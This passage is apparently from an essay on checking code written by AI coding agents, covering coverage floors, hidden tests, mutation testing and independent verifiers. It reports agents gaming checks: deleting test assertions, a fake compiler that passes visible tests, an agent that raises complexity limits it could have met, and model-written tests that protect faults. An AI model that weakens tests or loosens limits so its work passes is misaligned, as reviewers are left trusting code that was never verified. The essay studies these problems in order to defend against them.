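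It's unclear how often agents weaken tests in real projects. Milanese and colleagues counted modified tests that had lost all their assertions. These made up 0.79% of the tests modified in pull requests with an agent and 0.49% of those in other pull requests. Most cases came from a few projects, and in some the check may only have moved into a helper function. The researchers conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do. The count also leaves out assertions that stayed in place but became less strict.

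### The gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents work towards passing tests. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent received a specification and visible tests it could run while working. The researchers then ran held-out tests on the finished program.

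The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. In a database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows, and a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets. The study's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

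One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. A program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero, so a gap of zero isn't always good.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap varied widely. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, since the trend has an R² of 0.21, where 1 is a perfect fit.

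Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. In one extreme case, the search software that chose between an agent's attempts compared two compilers. The genuine one passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The other didn't compile anything, but it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. The software selected the fake because it ranked programs only by their scores on the visible tests.

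Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an agent that isn't gaming the tests can still have a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, widened it by 25 points on the C compiler, and made little difference on several other tasks. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so even the large improvement there is uncertain.

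A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision also had a gap, of 14.5 points. Its developers had relied on a respected collection of over 900 test programs, which checked whether valid code ran correctly. The compiler passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid code, but it failed to reject invalid programs. The developers' tests didn't check that part of the specification, so the gap could arise without cheating.

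SpecBench shows that agents can push a visible test score close to its maximum while the quality of their code varies widely. Coverage is probably easier to inflate this way, because code has to give the right answer to pass a good test but only has to run to count as covered. SpecBench didn't measure coverage, though, so its numbers don't predict how far a coverage floor would overstate the quality of a pull request. Its agents also used models that are now several generations old.

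### Agents that adjust limits or set up the measurement

Limits can also loosen when an agent is allowed to use its judgment. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), Böckeler describes rebuilding an internal dashboard with AI, using automated checks that limited file length and function complexity, among other things. The agent was allowed to raise a limit slightly if it judged that restructuring the code was unnecessary or impossible.

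The agent often raised the limit on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, but it didn't do this in any other category. Böckeler later discovered that complexity was the only category without custom guidance, so the agent had no instruction to treat an increase as a rare exception. When pushed, the agent suggested good ways to simplify the code, so at least some of the increases were probably avoidable.

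This is one developer's observation, without counts, and complexity may simply be harder to reduce than length. The check remained useful after an increase, because it would fail again if the code got worse. Even so, small concessions can add up. If an agent could lower an 80% coverage floor by one point whenever it considered a test unnecessary, ten such decisions would reduce it to 70%. Böckeler found the agent's exceptions a good place to start a code review, which is a reason to let agents propose them openly and have someone else approve them.

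An agent can also set up the coverage measurement. GitHub, for example, offers to generate a coverage workflow for a person to review. By default, the workflow gets only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage a bad workflow could do but doesn't ensure that its coverage figure is correct.

The main risk here seems to be an honest mistake, and mistakes that raise the coverage figure are the hardest to notice. Someone will probably investigate if the workflow skips half the tests, because coverage will look far too low, but nobody has an obvious reason to question the higher figure that results from leaving out a poorly tested folder. A reviewer can catch the omission by comparing the files in the first coverage report with those in the repository.

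### Separate ownership of the measurement

A team can guard against these problems by letting the author of a change propose edits to the tests and settings, but not approve them. Thresholds are the easiest to protect on GitHub because they are stored outside the code. According to GitHub, only repository owners, organization owners and administrators can set them, so a pull request can't lower them. But an agent with an administrator's credentials could lower them, so it should have an account with fewer rights. GitHub doesn't let its own cloud agent approve or merge pull requests.

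Exclusions and workflows are often stored in the repository, where a pull request can edit them. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file that assigns people or teams to other files and folders. A team can then require an owner to approve any change to those files before it is merged. GitHub uses the version of the ownership file on the branch that the pull request would merge into, so an author can't appoint a more lenient reviewer in the same pull request. The ownership file itself also needs an owner. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, so a typo could leave the workflows unprotected.

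Some tools combine settings from several places, and the team has to protect whichever one takes precedence:

- In Codecov, a configuration file in the repository overrides the organization-wide settings. A team can make Codecov always read that file from one named branch, so that an edit in a pull request has no effect on its own check.
- In SonarQube, only someone with permission to administer the project can set exclusions through the web interface. But Sonar's *Excluding from coverage or duplication* explains that a value set in the pipeline overrides that one, so the pipeline's configuration needs an owner as well.

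Merging requires an owner's approval, but an edited workflow could run before anyone has approved it. By default, GitHub waits for a person's permission before running workflows on its agent's pull requests, and it tells reviewers to be "especially alert" to changes in the workflow folder. The wait delays the agent's feedback, so since March administrators have been able to turn it off (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Turning it off is easier to justify if the workflows have no access to passwords or other secrets.

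The merge gate should rely on a clean machine. GitHub provides isolated, temporary machines, but it doesn't guarantee the same for machines that customers run themselves. A clean machine still runs whatever tests the pull request contains, including weakened ones. To catch these, the pipeline can also run the default branch's version of the tests on the new code. If an old test fails and the pull request has deleted it or edited it so that it passes, a reviewer should see the change.

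Monitoring the agent's work can help too. In the Qwen Team's experiments, monitoring the agent and removing badly specified tasks together cut the share of tasks solved by illegitimate means from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results come from training a model, so they don't show how well monitoring would work at a merge gate.

### The cost to legitimate test changes

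Many changes to old tests are necessary. If a shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, a test that expects no refund on day 40 has to change. An author who had broken the refund function by accident might make the same edit to get the test to pass. Only the requirement shows whether the edit is right, so a tool can flag the change but can't judge it from the code alone.

Requiring approval for every modified test would take up a lot of reviewers' time. Milanese and colleagues estimate that in a typical repository, among pull requests that involve an agent and change both production code and tests, about 45% modify existing tests that have no link to the changed code, and about 22% modify tests that do. Deletions are much rarer, at roughly 4–5% for each kind of test. An owner who has to approve nearly half of these pull requests may soon stop reading them carefully.

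Strict rules could also leave more outdated tests in place. Pull requests involving an agent already modify and delete tests less often than others, and extra obstacles would further discourage agents from correcting a wrong expected value. Restricting access to tests while the agent works has mixed effects. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that hiding tests nearly ended their exploitation but hurt honest performance, while making them read-only preserved performance but reduced exploitation less.

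A reasonable compromise is to let agents add tests freely and to give the ordinary reviewer a list of modified tests with their old and new expected values. An owner would need to approve only deleted or disabled tests, tests left without assertions, new exclusions, and changes to thresholds or workflows. The owner can quickly approve the deletion of a test that was removed along with the feature it tested, but a new exclusion deserves more time.

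## Mutation testing, specification-based tests and independent verifiers

Meeting a coverage floor doesn't show that tests check the results, that their expected values are right, or that they are independent of the code's author. Other checks can provide some of this evidence, but they require more resources and raise more false alarms.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect changes to the code. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) summarizes the classical procedure. A tool creates many "mutants", which are copies of the program with one small fault each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass.

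mutation score = (mutants killed ÷ all mutants) × 100%

The table shows six mutants of the refund function and how its two original tests respond.

| Change to the function | Day 10, expects a refund | Day 40, expects none | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days > 30` | Fails | Fails | Killed |
| `days >= 30` | Fails | Fails | Killed |
| Condition always true | Passes | Fails | Killed |
| Condition always false | Fails | Passes | Killed |
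| Line 4 does nothing | Fails | Passes | Killed |
| `days <= 30` | Passes | Passes | Survives |

The mutation score is 5 ÷ 6 = 83%. The main advantage of mutation testing over coverage is that it detects missing assertions. If someone removed the assertions from both tests, the score would fall to zero but coverage would stay at 100%.

The surviving mutant changes "fewer than 30" to "30 or fewer", which shows that no test uses day 30. The mutant also happens to be the correct version of the function. An author can respond with either of two new tests:

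| New test | On the existing code | On the mutant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no refund on day 30 | Passes | Fails | Kills the mutant and fixes the fault in place |
| Expects a refund on day 30 | Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault |

The test that expects no refund raises the score to 100%. A coding agent that has to kill surviving mutants while keeping all tests passing will tend to write that test unless it checks the requirement. Mutation testing can therefore confirm that tests check results, but it uses the existing code as the standard. This may be why suites chosen by mutation score detected hardly more faults than suites chosen by coverage in the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues.

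In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model writes tests that protect a fault. They planted faults in 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. A model then wrote tests from the old code, the faulty new code and the diff. Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests protected the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

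In practice the balance would be even worse, because many test generators keep only the tests that pass on the current code, which discards every test that reveals the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. They also followed the harmful tests through later pull requests and found that 83–91% still protected their fault at the end. However, the faults were artificial, and the model received no separate statement of what the code should do.

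### Mutation testing on changed code

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing because the tests have to run again for each mutant. If the relevant tests take a minute and a change produces 40 mutants, one machine needs 40 minutes. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) still lists computing cost among the obstacles to industrial use.

Google limits the work of mutation testing by mutating only changed code. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that makes at most one mutant per changed line. It skips lines that no test runs, because every mutant there would survive, and uninteresting code such as log messages. During code review, the change's author and reviewers see some of the surviving mutants, at most seven per file. A surviving mutant blocks the change only if a reviewer marks it as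 mandatory.

Human attention was as scarce as computing time. Google's developers at first considered 85% of reported mutants unproductive. Some of these were equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. In the refund function, `days <= 29` is equivalent to `days < 30` because days are whole numbers. Other mutants could be killed, but only with a pointless test, as when a mutant changed how much memory a list initially reserves. Over six years, Google used developers' feedback to filter out such mutants, and the productive share rose from 15% to 89%.

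Google doesn't calculate a mutation score for its codebase. Doing so would take too much computation, and Petrović and colleagues found that developers couldn't tell from a percentage what to do. A team that sets a minimum score anyway should expect code authors to spend time on tests for unproductive mutants.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority faults that Google's developers had fixed, to find out whether mutants point to faults that matter. For 70% of them, mutation testing of the faulty code would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests added with the fix later killed. But the developers who wrote those tests already knew the correct behavior. The 70% therefore measures how often a mutant would have drawn attention to a gap in the tests, and some test writers would have filled that gap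 with the wrong expected value.

The researchers also inspected 50 of the faults that had no such mutant. For 23 of these, they knew of no kind of mutation that would have helped. They concluded that mutation testing helps assess whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that uses an AI model to plant privacy faults, or mutants, in existing code and writes tests to catch them. The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes, and 277 of those tests added no line coverage. In trials with two messaging apps, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. These are hardening tests, which treat the current code as correct.

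*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* describes a later system that looks for faults in the change itself. A model infers what the change is supposed to do and what could go wrong. It plants those faults in the version before the change and writes tests that catch them. If one of these tests passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the change has altered some behavior, perhaps by mistake. Automatic assessors filter the results, and the system then sends an engineer a short message to ask whether the new behavior was intended.

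The team contacted engineers about 41 such cases, and the engineers confirmed eight faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. Finding a real fault in about one case in five is a good result, since dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. The system runs overnight, and only on changes that another model has flagged as risky. It also needs an earlier version with the right behavior, so it would be of little use for a new refund function.

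Small teams can use mutation testing too. In the dashboard project that Böckeler describes in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, one file had 100% statement coverage because a large acceptance test happened to run its code. The file had no unit tests of its own, and 13 mutants survived. Because mutation testing takes a lot of computation, Böckeler started incremental runs by hand instead of running them continuously. Checking whether the agent's tests expected the right behavior was harder, and Böckeler left it for another time.

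### Measuring tests against the request

The requirement is a better source of expected values than the code. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, propose a measure of how much of it the tests check:

prompt coverage = (requirements that at least one test covers ÷ all requirements in the prompt) × 100%

The prompt is the task description that the code-writing model receives, and a program splits it into separate requirements. To decide whether a test covers a requirement, an AI model reads the prompt and the test and estimates how likely it is that the test follows from the prompt. The researchers then make the model pay more attention to one requirement and repeat the estimate. Test T covers requirement Rᵢ if

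H(T | Rᵢ emphasized) − H(T | whole prompt) < τ

where H is the model's "surprise" at the test, which rises as the estimated likelihood falls, and τ is a threshold of zero or slightly less. The idea is that a test should surprise the model less when the model concentrates on the requirement that the test checks.

Suppose the prompt for the refund function has one sentence about the 30-day period and another about receipts, but the code never checks for a receipt. Tests for days 10 and 40 relate only to the first sentence, so prompt coverage should be 50% even though code coverage is 100%. Prompt coverage can therefore reveal missing logic, but it could easily fail to reveal that day 30 is untested, because the day-10 test already covers the sentence about the period.

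Tambon and colleagues tried using prompt coverage to guide test writing. They paired faulty programs for tasks from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems) with a few tests that had missed the fault. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, then added tests, given either the faulty code with the uncovered lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

| Guide for the new tests | HumanEval+: triggered | HumanEval+: detected | LiveCodeBench: triggered | LiveCodeBench: detected |
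|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 61.4% | 18.2% | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Prompt coverage | 92.0% | 48.9% | 76.5% | 57.4% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions differed in more than the measure of coverage. When code coverage guided the model, it also worked from faulty code, which Konstantinou and colleagues had already found makes tests worse on its own. A third condition, with the plain prompt and no markings, would show how much the markings contribute. For now, the results support writing tests from the requirement more clearly than they support using prompt coverage as a measure.

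The method is also limited because it needs access to a model's internal calculations, which rules out closed models. Its value depends on which model does the measuring. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, going from zero to full prompt coverage raised the estimated chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points with Qwen2.5-Coder, but only 15 with Gemma 3. Another limit is that the tasks were short. Guidance by code coverage found nine faults that guidance by prompt coverage missed, so it may be worth using both.

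A team can get part of the benefit without a model by listing the requirements in a request and naming at least one test for each.

### How aviation uses coverage

Avionics developers already have to keep such a list. DO-178C, the main guidance for certifying airborne software, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Chen, teams at levels A to D check that each high-level requirement has tests for normal and abnormal conditions, and that each test traces back to a requirement.

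They look at structural coverage, the general term for line, branch and similar measures, only afterwards. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes the goal as showing that the requirements-based tests are adequate or providing data to improve them.

Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) explain in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* why the previous version of the guidance also called for both kinds of analysis. Comparing tests with requirements generally finds functions that nobody implemented but tends to miss code that no requirement asks for. Structural coverage generally does the reverse.

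An uncovered line can therefore mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the line shouldn't be there. An agent that is given a list of uncovered lines and adds tests until all are covered never has to decide which of these is true. A team could require the agent to name the requirement behind each line, write the test from that requirement, and ask a person about any line without one.

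At level A, tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the stricter measure mentioned in the first section. The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, make every decision and every condition within it take each possible outcome, and show that each condition can change its decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose the shop gives a refund only if `days < 30`, the item is unopened and the customer has a receipt. Four tests are enough:

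| Day | Unopened | Receipt | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | No |

Each of the last three tests changes one condition from the top row, and the outcome changes with it. Trying every combination would take eight tests. The tool vendor LDRA notes that a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for all combinations. With six conditions, that is 7 tests instead of 64.

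Even these four tests miss the fault on day 30. The guidance relies on testers to derive that test from the requirement, and a tester who reads "up to and including day 30" is likely to try the boundary. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes structural coverage as one measure of how complete the testing is, and warns against judging quality by anything short of testing every input.

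DO-178C also requires independence for some of its objectives, meaning that the person who verifies an item can't be the person who wrote it, and the team has to document the separation. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 33 of 71 objectives at level A as requiring independence, compared with 5 of 26 at level D. Other published counts of the independent objectives are slightly lower but follow the same downward pattern from level to level. A team that uses coding agents could likewise require separate verification only where a failure would be serious.

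### Held-out tests

Held-out tests give a team evidence that the agent can't influence by editing the tests or fitting its code to them. Someone other than the agent writes them from the requirement and stores them where the agent has no access, and the pipeline runs them on the finished pull request. SpecBench found gaps between results on visible and hidden tests, which are a good reason to use held-out tests for large tasks.

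When a hidden test fails, the agent needs some information to repair the code, but showing it the test would mean the test is no longer hidden. Sion and April propose giving the agent the input, the result its code produced and the requirement it violated, but not the test code or a suggested fix. The agent could still write a special case for that input, so a team can limit the number of attempts and keep some tests for a final check that reports only pass or fail.

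Hidden tests can also check behavior that the requirement doesn't specify. In a pilot by Sion and April, an agent's programs passed the hidden tests for 19 of 20 short tasks. The only failure was on a test of negative input, for which the task description specified no behavior. An agent can't dispute a test it has never seen, so a person should compare a failing hidden test with the requirement before treating the failure as a fault in the code.

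### A verifier in a fresh context

Agents produce code so quickly that another AI system will often have to write these independent tests. Sion and April tested whether such a verifier finds more problems than the agent that built the program.

The researchers tested three services, each with ten written requirements. One handled documents and payments, another room bookings, and the third equipment loans. To avoid relying only on their own material, the researchers had two AI models from other companies write the booking and loan services, including the hidden tests and faults. Each of the 46 planted faults was a small edit to a correct reference program, and the edited program passed a short set of visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

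Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service five times and wrote its own tests. Verifiers then wrote tests in new conversations, without seeing the builder's tests or reasoning. Some worked from the specification alone and some from the specification and the code together. Others wrote tests from the specification, froze them, then read the code and added more. These verifiers all used the same model as the builder, but in a final condition GPT-5.5 followed the last of these procedures. The verifiers that read the code also received up to six surviving mutants and could add tests to kill them.

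| Author of the tests | Documents and payments (14 faults) | Room booking (17) | Equipment loans (15) | Average detection | Correct programs blocked | Blocked after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Verifier, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
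| Verifier, specification then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The same-model verifier that read the specification and then the code did best. It detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but it comes from few faults, none of them from the loans service. Of the verifier's 220 detections across the five runs, 27 came only from the tests it wrote from the specification, 7 only from the tests it added after reading the code, and 186 from both.

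The builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, so they would probably have met even a strict minimum. But they didn't test subtle interactions between requirements, which standard mutants don't necessarily imitate.

Verifiers that began with the specification alone also raised at least one open question about unclear points in it in 91.1% of their runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, such as how to compare names with letters outside the basic English alphabet. The same-model verifiers that started from the specification raised that question in most of their runs, but neither the builder, nor GPT-5.5, nor the verifier that saw the code from the start ever did. A shared misreading often begins with an ambiguous sentence, so these questions could be as valuable as the tests.

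### Why correct programs failed

All 15 of the builder's final programs were correct in every condition, so each block in the table is a false alarm. Many came from a defect in the test runner, which called every test function without arguments. Many of the verifiers' tests were parameterized, meaning that one function runs on a list of inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference. The defect affected 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the study counted as invalid.

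The original scoring left these tests out of the detection rates, which made the verifiers look slightly worse than they were, but counted the tests as failures when deciding whether to block a program. Sion and April later ran the same tests properly, without asking any model for new ones. The specification-then-code verifier's detection rate rose to 96.1% (221 of 230 attempts), compared with 85.2% (196) for the builder. The verifier's false blocks fell from 14 to 8.

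Sion and April attribute most of the blocks to the defect. This is only just true of the four verifiers together, whose blocks fell from 42 to 20, and the best verifier still blocked more than half of the correct programs. Only 0.7% of its tests were genuinely wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a program. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%.

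When Sion and April counted only tests that the reference program passed, two blocks remained. Both came from tests requiring the service to accept passwords made of characters that can't be encoded, which the specification neither requires nor forbids. A team reviewing a new feature has no reference program to filter its tests, so 8 of 15 is a better guide to the false alarms it might see.

None of the false reports made a program incorrect. In one run, the builder pointed out that the tests had been called without their arguments and left its code unchanged.

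Because no program was faulty, the study couldn't measure how often a verifier would stop a faulty one. It also couldn't test the best argument for using a second provider, that a different model may not share the builder's misreadings, because the builder hadn't misread anything. GPT-5.5 may also have been weaker at this task or less thorough, since it used about 70,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per service, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier. The result supports starting with a fresh conversation, which is the easier step, but doesn't rule out using another provider.

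### Adding the checks to a coverage floor

| Check | What it adds | Cost | False alarms | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing of changed lines | Shows whether tests check results | A run of the relevant tests for each mutant | Equivalent or pointless mutants, 85% of reports at Google before filtering | Wrong expected values and missing requirements |
| Tests traced to requirements | Takes expected values from outside the code | Clear requirements and a record of which test checks which | Tests that misread the requirement | Misreadings shared with the code, and mistakes in the requirement |
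| Held-out tests | Prevents the agent from editing the tests or fitting code to them | A separate, protected test suite | Tests that demand more than the requirement | Behavior that nobody thought to test |
| Verifier in a fresh context | Finds cases the builder didn't think of, and unclear requirements | 67,000–126,000 tokens per small service | 6 to 8 of 15 correct programs for the same-model verifiers | Misreadings that both models share |

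It makes sense to check the coverage floor before mutation testing, as Google does, because a mutant on an uncovered line only repeats what the coverage report already shows. Surviving mutants are more useful as review comments than as the basis for a minimum score. The team should require the agent to quote the requirement behind any expected value it adds to kill a mutant. If the requirement doesn't determine the value, a person should choose it.

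Tests that trace to a clear requirement can block a merge, provided the agent may dispute a test but not edit it. Held-out tests can also block a merge once someone has checked them against the requirement. A verifier's objections should only be advisory at first, while the team records how many turn out to be right. Given the token cost and the time people spend on false alarms, it is best to use the verifier first on changes to payments, permissions and similar code. The software that runs the verifier's tests should report a crash inside a test separately from a wrong result in the program. Separate reporting would have exposed the defect in Sion and April's study much sooner.

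The refund function meets the coverage floor, and mutation testing draws attention to day 30. If the requirement says "up to and including day 30", a test written from it checks for a refund on that day, fails, and blocks the merge. If the request only mentions "a 30-day refund period", the builder and the verifier may both guess wrong. In that case, the most useful result is a question to the shop about what should happen on day 30.
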